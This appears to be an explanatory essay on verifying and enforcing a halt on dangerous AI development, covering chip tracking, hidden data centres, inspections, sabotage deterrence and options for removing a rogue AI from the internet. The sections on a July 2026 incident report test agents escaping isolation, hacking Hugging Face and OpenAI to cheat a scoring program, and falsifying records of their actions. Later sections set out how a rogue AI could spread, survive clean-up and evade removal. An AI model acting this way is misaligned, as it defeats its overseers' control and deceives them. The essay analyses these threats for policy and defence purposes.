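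Inspections can work against biological weapons, but slowly. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, when its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme in July 1995, more than four years after inspections began. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could make the same objections to inspections of their work.

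Despite inspections, Iran hid its enrichment work for about 17 years and Iraq for about nine. The Soviet germ programme, which was not inspected, stayed hidden only a little longer than Iran's. Neither Iran nor Iraq had a bomb when outsiders found the work, whereas the Soviet Union had factories ready to make weapons. Most of that difference is probably due to the materials each weapon needs, although the Soviet Union also had far more money and scientists. Exiles, defectors and a lost war, rather than routine inspections, exposed these programmes, which supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers.

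### How far AI chips resemble enriched uranium

AI chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few very expensive plants, and a dangerous project needs large quantities. Chips would be easier to control in some ways. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea built centrifuges in secret or with smuggled parts, but no country has secretly built a factory for the most advanced chips. A centrifuge hall that could make a bomb's worth of uranium each year needs at most a few hundred kilowatts, while the 40,000 H100s that could repeat Grok 4's training in a year draw more than 50 megawatts with cooling. Chips also wear out with heavy use, but uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years.

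The first difficulty with controlling AI chips like nuclear material is that chips have far more civilian users. The IAEA monitors roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, almost all of them run by governments or licensed companies. If only a tenth of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents were in clusters of 100, inspectors would have 22,000 sites to visit. Tighter rules on chips would also affect universities, hospitals, film studios and anyone who uses a chatbot, whereas few people outside the nuclear industry would notice tighter rules on enriched uranium.

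Chips are also easier to resell than highly enriched uranium, which has no legal second-hand market and would attract police attention in most countries if someone tried to buy it. Companies routinely sell used servers, and Chinese dealers can openly sell smuggled chips. Laboratories can often trace stray nuclear material to its source from its composition, and dust in a building may reveal past enrichment, but a computation leaves no such residue once its owner has deleted the files.

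Each nuclear bomb needs its own supply of fissile material, so safeguards can tolerate small losses and still limit how many bombs a country can build. A trained AI model can be copied without limit. Controls on chips might therefore fail completely if a single cluster evaded them for the few months needed to train one.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has also stayed fairly stable since the 1940s, because it depends mostly on physics. Designers have reduced it, but only by a factor of a few over decades. The computation needed for a given AI capability has recently fallen by about two-thirds each year. If the uranium requirement had fallen as fast, the IAEA's 25 kilograms would have shrunk to less than half a gram after ten years.

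## Secret AI projects

Better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability, so a secret AI project, unlike a secret uranium plant, could fit into a smaller building every year. How long a government could keep such a project going depends partly on why it wants one. It may be cheating on a halt it signed, continuing AI research that it has forbidden to everyone else, or sabotaging its rivals' projects to hold them back.

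### Finding a hidden data centre

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, base *How to Catch a GPU* on the rule that inspectors must control chips wherever there are enough of them to break an agreement. The inspectors would have to prevent violations in the data centres they monitor, make sure every new chip goes to one of those data centres, and find any chips already hidden.

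Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to monitor data centres and track new chips even if the limit falls a long way, because as a crude fallback they could cut a data centre's power or stop the few factories that make the chips. Costs would rise as the limit fell. The paper doesn't grade methods by how soon they will be ready, and it leaves aside whether governments would accept any of this.

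Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the forbidden cluster shrinks. The last column of this table is based on the same assumption as before, that an H100 does 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a year.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider can see | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 megawatts | A site that is difficult to conceal | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant on a small building | 4 years |
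| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 38 years |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 380 years |

Small clusters may not stay harmless. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, it falls a hundredfold in about four years, and a cluster of 1,000 chips could then do in five months what takes 100,000 chips five months today.

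Cooling equipment makes larger sites easier to detect. A building of 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100s, but a cooling tower on a building that size would be unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have one. In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding data centres.

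Knowing where to look for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, told 404 Media that some are too obscure to turn up in news, rumours or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

Sales records account for more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings for only 15% of the total because it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, roughly the most a hidden cluster could contain. They conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000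 chips if a government is actively hiding it.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The missing 1.5% would be about 330,000 of today's 22 million H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in six weeks if one owner had them all in one place.

### Builders, repair crews and informants

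A large site leaves other traces, because many people have to build, supply and repair it. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and staff would be needed on site to replace parts and clean cables.

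Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, reach a similar conclusion about data centres on the seabed, which they consider a comparatively unlikely hiding place. Powering and cooling them would be feasible, but the constant repairs would be a severe obstacle. Construction would also be conspicuous. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure hull, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables.

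Investigators could question suppliers to find secret data centres on land. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so the sellers' records could expose a site. They also propose borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a building with its plans, to help show that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms.

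*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining such traces, including import records, building permits, electricity and water use, and job advertisements, as banks do when they look for money laundering ("AML" stands for anti-money laundering). Combining them helps because each one alone is weak evidence. If one building in 10,000 hides a data centre, and each of four independent clues is ten times as likely there as elsewhere, a building that shows all four has about an even chance of hiding one, which would justify a visit.

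People may be the best source of information about secret AI projects. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and usable in less than a year. But a large workforce doesn't guarantee quick exposure, as the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat showed, and a small site has fewer employees who might talk. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' AI computing without those countries' cooperation.

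There are few published estimates of the chance that a secret AI project would be detected. One participant in the online debate about the AI Futures Project's plan put it at over 70%, and expected other governments to bomb the site afterwards. This is an informal guess about a world that takes the danger very seriously. It gives no time limit, which matters because a 70% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 11% a year, so a project that needed only two years would escape discovery almost 80% of the time.

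### Breakout time

Nuclear negotiators use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need, once it decided to, to make enough material for a bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. If a forbidden model takes C FLOP to train and a government that abandons a halt has N H100s, a rough formula for AI is

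breakout time = time to prepare the chips + C / (N × 1.3 × 10²²) years.

If a dangerous model took 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, ten times as much as Grok 4, a government that switched 500,000 registered H100s from inference to training would need about nine months, plus time to prepare the chips. With 50,000 hidden H100s, it would need almost eight years. Switching the registered chips might still be less dangerous, because inspectors at those sites would see it begin, whereas no outsider would know when the hidden project had started.

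The halt holds only if other governments can detect a secret project and stop it before it finishes training. Slower training gives them longer to act and gives informants longer to come forward. Heavily used AI chips may also last only about five years, so a hidden project that took ten would have to replace all its chips from a market that inspectors were watching.

Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for a bomb because a capable model can help build its successor, so the last stretch may go much faster than the first. A September 2026 proposal to apply the Iran deal's method to AI therefore aims for a breakout time of two to three years, so that at least one year should remain even if the estimate is badly wrong. The limits would be adjustable. If a better training method leaked, governments would consider deleting their strongest models. If someone published a model above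 the permitted level, governments would reduce the number of chips that anyone could hold. Deleting models could set everyone back only as far as the best open-weights model, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. In its scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the rest of the world has about 200 million. The estimate depends on computing power driving most progress and on few new methods leaking to the hidden project. Astral Codex Ten, which supports the plan, accepts that a deal between two governments that distrust each other can no longer work once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model. It wants whatever the deal is needed for to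 be finished within a decade or two.

### Foreign inspectors inside the companies

A company could also break the rules in a data centre that everyone knows about. To prevent this, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, propose "whole-lab inspection" in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The United States and China would place inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.

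This is attractive because it needs no new technology. AI companies already keep logs of their experiments, and Choussat and Khoja say that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents could search these records for possible violations. Inspectors could then enforce rules that they could not enforce by counting chips, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised, how much computation a company uses to run models internally, or which skills it may improve through post-training.

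Choussat and Khoja compare their proposal to the inspections in which the United States and Russia counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades. A closer precedent began in 1988, when American inspectors were stationed beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors beside a rocket plant in Utah. They stayed for years, but they checked what left the plants and did not read the engineers' letters. The proposal would require AI companies to reveal far more.

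The obvious objection to inspections is that they would expose trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets already leak, because employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat, and because foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack the networks. They are probably right about much of the research, but an inspector could get nearly all of the secrets, more than a thief would. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and China would start racing again with the same knowledge. The United States would have lost its lead, which China might see as a reason to sign.

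Shared knowledge could also help both governments cheat. In the forum debate about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, one participant asked what would happen if inspected companies discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would learn of it, and each could secretly run it on a few hidden chips. The agreement would then depend on both governments being too afraid of the technology to use it, which is a harder condition to meet than agreeing to inspections.

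The inspectors would see only the places that admitted them. To rule out hidden laboratories, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which can reveal large sites but not small ones. Inspections could also compromise customers' privacy, since a company's logs may contain their data. A government could expel the inspectors, but that would at least be a clear warning, which the other side could treat as the start of a breakout.

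Whole-lab inspection would probably detect violations at the big companies better than any remote check could. Choussat and Khoja think it could be enough to sustain many years of delay while the two countries developed more thorough and sophisticated checks. Inspection would do little against an undeclared state laboratory.

### Making AI research a state secret

A government might also try to suppress AI research by classifying it. One participant in the debate about *AI 2040* proposed restricting advanced methods to researchers with a security clearance and punishing anyone who passed them on. He argued that most progress has come from laboratories sharing their ideas, as Google did with the transformer, so a ban on sharing would slow everybody down. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to this if there were political will for it, but said that secrecy would make it harder for the public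 to judge the risks.

Secrecy slows the researchers it excludes without necessarily slowing the government. When American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, their research continued, and five years later the United States had a bomb. GCHQ kept its ideas about public-key cryptography secret while it went on using and refining them. Classification would stop AI research only if the government also refused to do any itself, which seems unlikely if it considered the subject important enough to classify.

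A state project could be large. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national effort that would draw 7.4 gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. Generating that much power might cost about $8 billion, which the government could afford, but it could hardly hide the power stations. Foreign governments would know the project existed, even if they didn't know what it had achieved.

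Governments already buy AI hardware secretly. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that in May 2026 the United States approved a secret $9 billion for its intelligence agencies to acquire AI chips and infrastructure. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy at most 290,000, which could repeat Grok 4's training in seven weeks. The summary suggests that the agencies were short of chips for using AI, and there is no sign that they planned to train a frontier model. But if Congress banned private research and exempted these agencies, they would have hardware to continue the research.

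The secret project would also have to protect its results. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, investigated the security of such a project for Gladstone AI, a company they founded. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they found that neither existing data centres nor the AI companies could stop another state from stealing a model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* recommends purpose-built, fortress-like data centres. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) One precaution is to limit how fast data can leave. At 25 kilobits a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take ten years. An employee could carry it out much faster on a pocket-sized drive, so guards would have to search everyone entering or leaving.

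Other countries would be under no obligation to stop. China is about six months behind, so an American ban on private research would mainly change who did the work in the United States, unless Washington could also restrain Chinese laboratories. Washington would have to do this while plainly continuing its own research, and few governments would accept inspections on those terms. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar double standard, but members without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament in return.

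The losses at home would fall on people outside the project. Universities could not teach or study the restricted methods, and independent researchers could not test the strongest models for dangers. Most computer owners would notice no change, because the ban would restrict knowledge rather than computers. But the ban would become less effective as foreign researchers discovered the same methods, and British cryptographers kept their lead for only six and a half years.

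### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments might restrain one another without a treaty or inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the leading powers already can. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

A country that built superintelligence before anyone else could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to prevent the attempt, and AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A rival could begin with espionage, move on to covert cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. A country that expects this has little to gain from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the cold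 war's mutual assured destruction.

They want governments to make the threat more stable by stating in advance which steps they would take and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They combine the threat with measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and with investment in each country's own chips and armed forces.

Under MAIM, countries could continue to develop AI as long as none made a bid for dominance. To enforce a halt, the threat would also have to cover ordinary work, such as the next large training run at an American company. China would have to be willing to risk a war over that run, and the United States would have to believe that China was willing.

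Secret sabotage is a weak deterrent because a threat deters only people who know about it, and a saboteur usually wants the damage to look like an accident. Large training runs already fail so often that the victims might repair the system and carry on. Covert sabotage can therefore delay a project, as Stuxnet did in Iran, without persuading its owners to give it up. Supply problems could lengthen the delay. TIME reports Gladstone's warning that China makes many of the generators and transformers in American data centres and could hold back replacements after an attack.

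### Could sabotage work for decades?

Critics of MAIM doubt that governments could see each other's progress clearly enough for it to work. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the number of chips is a poor guide to what a laboratory has achieved, as DeepSeek's cheap models suggested, and that a breakthrough might come too fast for anyone to respond. A government that misread the signs could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Teague and colleagues note that deterrence, like a treaty, depends on finding a rival's computing power.

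Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In the cold war, each side threatened to retaliate if the other attacked, and a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, possibly on another nuclear power's territory, because of what it believed its rival's computers were about to do. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that deterrence needs a line both sides can recognise early enough to act, and that a sudden acceleration in AI research might not provide one.

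Supporters can reply that large AI projects leak. Choussat and Khoja expect that if a country raced ahead, its secrets would reach its rivals, warning them and helping them catch up. They treat sabotage as a fallback in case one side refuses inspections, a more modest role than holding AI back for decades.

If the threat of attack alone didn't work, holding a project back for decades would be hard, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each successful attack delays the target by two years, the highest estimate for Stuxnet, and a failed attack lets it finish. A twenty-year delay would then take ten successes in a row. If each attack had a 90% chance of working, all ten would work about 35% of the time. If each also carried a 5% risk of open conflict, the risk over ten attacks would be about 40%. These probabilities are invented, but the risk of conflict would probably grow as the target learned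 to recognise attacks and defended itself better.

The target could also spread its training over more sites, leaving saboteurs with no single data centre to disable. They might then turn to the chip supply chain, which Choussat and Khoja call the most fragile industry in the world. Attacking it would do far more damage to ordinary computing than attacking one laboratory. TSMC makes processors for phones and laptops as well as AI chips, so if sabotage or war closed its factories, people everywhere would have trouble replacing their computers.

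## Removing a hostile AI system from the internet

Treaties, inspections and sabotage can at best keep people from building a dangerous AI system. Removing one that had already escaped its owner's control would require finding every computer it was running on. Vox noted that companies already run models like Claude and ChatGPT in several data centres at once, and that a rogue AI could quickly copy itself to every server it had access to. Removing it might then require shutting down the internet, or large parts of it.

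The full argument has four steps:

1. A capable enough system could break into most networked computers.
2. If people cleaned only some of those computers, copies on the others would survive and spread again.
3. Nobody could be sure which computers still held a copy.
4. Only removing the networked computers would therefore get rid of the system.

If all this is right, a society could escape domination by such a system only by living with far fewer computers.

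### Whether it could enter most computers

The best evidence so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. An agent is a program in which a model takes actions by itself, such as running commands. These agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have been looking for clues about how the test's scoring program worked so they could cheat it.

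The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The blogger Dubach writes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to any software it shipped.

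Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Others continued inside OpenAI's network until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to begin stopping the tests (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the unreleased model behind most of the attack and delayed some of its training runs.

So a capable system could probably get into many well-run companies, and OpenAI expects open models to reach similar ability soon. But the agents reached only dozens of servers, a tiny part of the internet. They were also running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. We can therefore infer little from the incident about how a system would fare if it had to run on stolen hardware.

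Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, have so far reached only computers that share a particular flaw. Conficker, one of the most successful, infected roughly 1% of the world's PCs. An AI system that kept finding new flaws could spread much further. In November 2026 Google's security researchers reported an AI tool that turns security patches into working attacks without human help, according to IPinfo's *The Internet Brief #2* (2026). But the claim that a hostile AI system could infect most networked computers is a guess, because computers differ a great deal and owners who noticed the break-ins would start unplugging their machines.

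### Whether copies would survive a clean-up

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. It infected millions of PCs, 15 million by the highest estimates. Each day the worm generated a list of web addresses where its makers could leave instructions, so security companies and internet registries worked together to register those addresses first. The makers lost control and never did much with the worm.

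In 2015, though, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million computers still carried the worm, six years after its makers had lost control of it. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. If infections peaked at ten million, they fell by about 0.1% a day. At that rate, it would take about forty years to get down to the last computer.

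A simple model shows what decides whether an intruder dies out. Let b be the number of computers each copy would enter per day if every computer were vulnerable, v the share that still are, and c the share of copies that defenders remove each day. The intruder keeps spreading as long as

b × v > c.

Suppose each copy of a hostile AI would infect 10 computers a day if none were secured, and defenders remove half the copies every day. The AI then dies out once owners have secured more than 95% of computers. If defenders remove only 0.1% of copies a day, as with Conficker, the AI survives even if each copy infects only one new computer every two and a half years.

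Owners therefore wouldn't have to clean every computer at once, but they would have to clean them far faster than Conficker's victims did. An AI system that found new flaws would also keep raising v. Conficker survived but became harmless because it needed instructions. A copy of a capable AI system could keep operating without them, although copies that lost contact could no longer coordinate.

### Whether anyone could tell which computers were clean

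OpenAI was slow to detect the attack, even though it owned the computers. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and only then did OpenAI realise that the two companies were dealing with the same attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Some agents had also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they checked.

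In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus.

An owner who can't tell whether a computer is infected can still erase it and reinstall everything from a trusted copy. The July 2024 CrowdStrike failure shows how fast people can repair computers in place. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete a file. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% were running again six days later. At that pace, repairing a billion PCs would take about two years, though owners could automate a lot of the work. But the owners in 2024 could see that their machines were broken and badly wanted them back, whereas most victims of the Conficker worm noticed nothing.

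Erasing a computer's disk does not always remove a hostile program. In 2018 the Slovak company ESET described a malicious program called LoJax that hides in the chip that starts the computer and survives even a new hard disk. To remove it, owners would have to rewrite that chip or throw the machine away. So the argument is right that some computers might have to be thrown away, but it does not show that all of them would.

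### Where a large model can run

The main limit on the argument is the memory needed to hold a model's parameters. Developers can save space by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the open model Kimi K2.5, then needs

10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes (GB).

An ordinary PC has about 16 GB.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 16 GB PCs needed for the weights alone |
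|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 10 GB | 1 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 36 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 32 |

The real numbers would be higher, since the operating system and the user's own programs also take up memory.

Thirty-two home PCs could split a large model between them, as the machines in the Agora project did, but every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each hop between homes took 30 milliseconds, the network delay alone would be about a second per token. A long hacking job might need 100,000 tokens, which would take more than a day, and the chain would break whenever somebody switched off a PC. The system could still do harm, because it could run many chains in parallel.

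Large models run much better on a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB of memory. The world's AI chips would fill fewer than three million such servers, and Epoch AI has already traced more than three quarters of leading AI chips to their owners. Defenders facing a very large model could therefore concentrate on data centres and well-equipped offices, and cut their power if necessary. They could also use the chip registers that MIRI's treaty would create to find places to search.

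That list would miss the many ordinary servers that have 500 GB of memory or more and could run such a model without AI chips, at perhaps a few words a second. Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory in 2025.

A large model's size also slows its spread. The Conficker worm was well under a megabyte, while a model with 500 GB of weights takes about eleven hours to copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Storing the model is easier than running it, however, and a system could cut its weights into pieces and hide them on thousands of home PCs. The pieces would do nothing until a person or a surviving copy reassembled them on a large machine, but somebody might have to guard the large machines for years to prevent that.

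### The reply from smaller models

Supporters of the argument can answer that a dangerous system may not need a trillion parameters. gpt-oss-20b outperforms GPT-3 with about a ninth of its parameters. If smaller models keep improving like this, a model that fits on a laptop might one day do what takes a data centre now, and the search would again have to cover nearly every computer.

A hostile system could also divide the work. A few large copies on hidden servers could plan, while small models or ordinary malicious programs on millions of PCs carried out their instructions. Criminals already control large numbers of infected PCs this way. Destroying the large copies would leave the PCs infected but without instructions, much as happened with Conficker, unless the small models were capable enough to carry on alone.

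Models capable of such attacks are probably too large to run on ordinary computers at present. OpenAI describes the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its largest commercial models, and says the agents driving the attack used an extraordinary amount of reasoning. That takes a lot of inference on good hardware. Limited memory therefore keeps such models off ordinary computers for now, but this protection weakens as methods improve, as a limit on training does.

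### Three emergency options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examines what the United States could do alone, quickly and worldwide if an AI system threatened the survival of the US government or of humanity.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The explosions would send out electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, a pulse reaches 50,000 volts a metre, so a wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows would cut this to about a tenth, and data centres may well have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around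 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would probably do more damage to power grids than to well-shielded computers, and people would need electricity to fight whatever was left of the AI system. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and fire back. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be viable.

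Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, and he considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The internet consists of about 200,000 separate networks, which tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly all of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would have to control most of those companies simultaneously, and many are foreign.
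- **Names.** The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of it, and nine of the twelve are American. If all the root servers stopped, most look-ups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. An AI system could keep its own list of numerical addresses and hardly notice.
- **Cables.** Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites, and undersea cables carry almost all traffic between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest sites and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Cutting everything is physically impossible on any useful timescale, because companies also have private links and satellites.

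Vermeer thinks that attacks on routing or domain names might be feasible for a while, but doubts that they would stop a clever system. None of the three methods would delete any copies of the system. People would still have to delete them, and organise that work without the internet.

The third option is software that hunts the hostile system. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread like a worm and use up the computing power that the hostile system needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would break into infected computers and delete the hostile system. It would have to be skilled enough to win and still obey people, and Vermeer suspects that it may not be possible to build one that does both. Its owners could run it on whole data centres, which would give it an advantage over a system running on stolen machines. He rates hunting software as more likely to work than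 a pulse or a shutdown, but calls it highly speculative.

He concludes that existing tools may not be effective, so governments should prevent such a crisis and make plans with other countries before one starts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played the US National Security Council and decided how to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

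Vermeer's conditions make the problem harder than it might be. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because they aren't global. He accepts that authorities might prefer those measures where they could identify the targets. They could often do so if the AI were a trillion-parameter model.

### What a shutdown would cost

In November 2026, Microsoft's email failed for a day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States, and customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble using their accounts. Many people feared that a large attack had begun, and Nautilus reported that the failures were increasing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks.

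The evidence points to ordinary faults. In its final report on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden server defect that surfaced when maintenance coincided with rerouted Teams traffic and North America's busiest hours. As servers froze, their traffic moved to healthy ones and overloaded those too. The US transportation secretary said a router had flooded the FAA's network during routine maintenance, though the FAA had not yet published a confirmed cause. Chase traced its fault to a software bug. International Business Times' *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* lists 13 faults reported that month. Nine of the organisations confirmed theirs, and none of those nine blamed hackers.

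AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that organisations are hurrying to repair old software because AI models can find and exploit flaws so fast, and that hurried changes can cause failures. Some of the engineers Walker interviewed doubt that AI contributed even indirectly. There had been three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. One real attack did occur in the same fortnight. IPinfo reports that someone exploited a tool that many websites use and put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations in a day.

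The failures do show how much people depend on networks. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, and users in more than 70 countries reported problems, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). British hospitals cancelled some operations, and some staff went back to paper records. The consultants Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights on the day of the FAA's failure, though the failure did not cause all of them, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). In 2024 the faulty CrowdStrike update hit fewer than 1% of Windows computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

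A worldwide shutdown would be far worse. The world produces about $300 billion of goods and services a day, so a shutdown that stopped a fifth of that would cost $60 billion a day. Hospitals, payments and power grids would fail together, and the people who repair them would have trouble reaching one another. Leaders would hesitate to order a shutdown, and a hostile system could use the delay to spread.

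### Ways to avoid disconnecting

Better software would leave an intruder fewer ways in. Many serious flaws come from programming languages that let a program read or write the wrong part of memory. Google reported that such errors made up 76% of the security flaws found in its Android phone system in 2019 but 24% in 2024, after its programmers wrote most new code in safer languages. Replacing all the world's old code would take decades, although AI models could speed it up. Rushed repairs can also break machines, as the CrowdStrike update showed, so companies would need to test changes on a few machines before sending them to millions.

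*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that measures able to stop a superintelligence would also protect people against a rogue state or a company that used one to seize power. It is very uncertain whether any measures could stop one, since nobody can test a defence against a system that doesn't exist yet. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

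Separate networks keep a failure or an intruder from spreading. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the outage became worldwide partly because a containment mechanism failed, and that Microsoft now plans to divide its servers into smaller groups. Power stations and hospitals could keep their most important machines off the internet altogether, but people still carry files to such machines. In 2016 the operators of the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany found the Conficker worm on USB sticks and on a computer that had no internet connection. A 500 GB AI model would be hard to smuggle in unnoticed on an ordinary USB stick, so separation should work better against a large model than against a worm.

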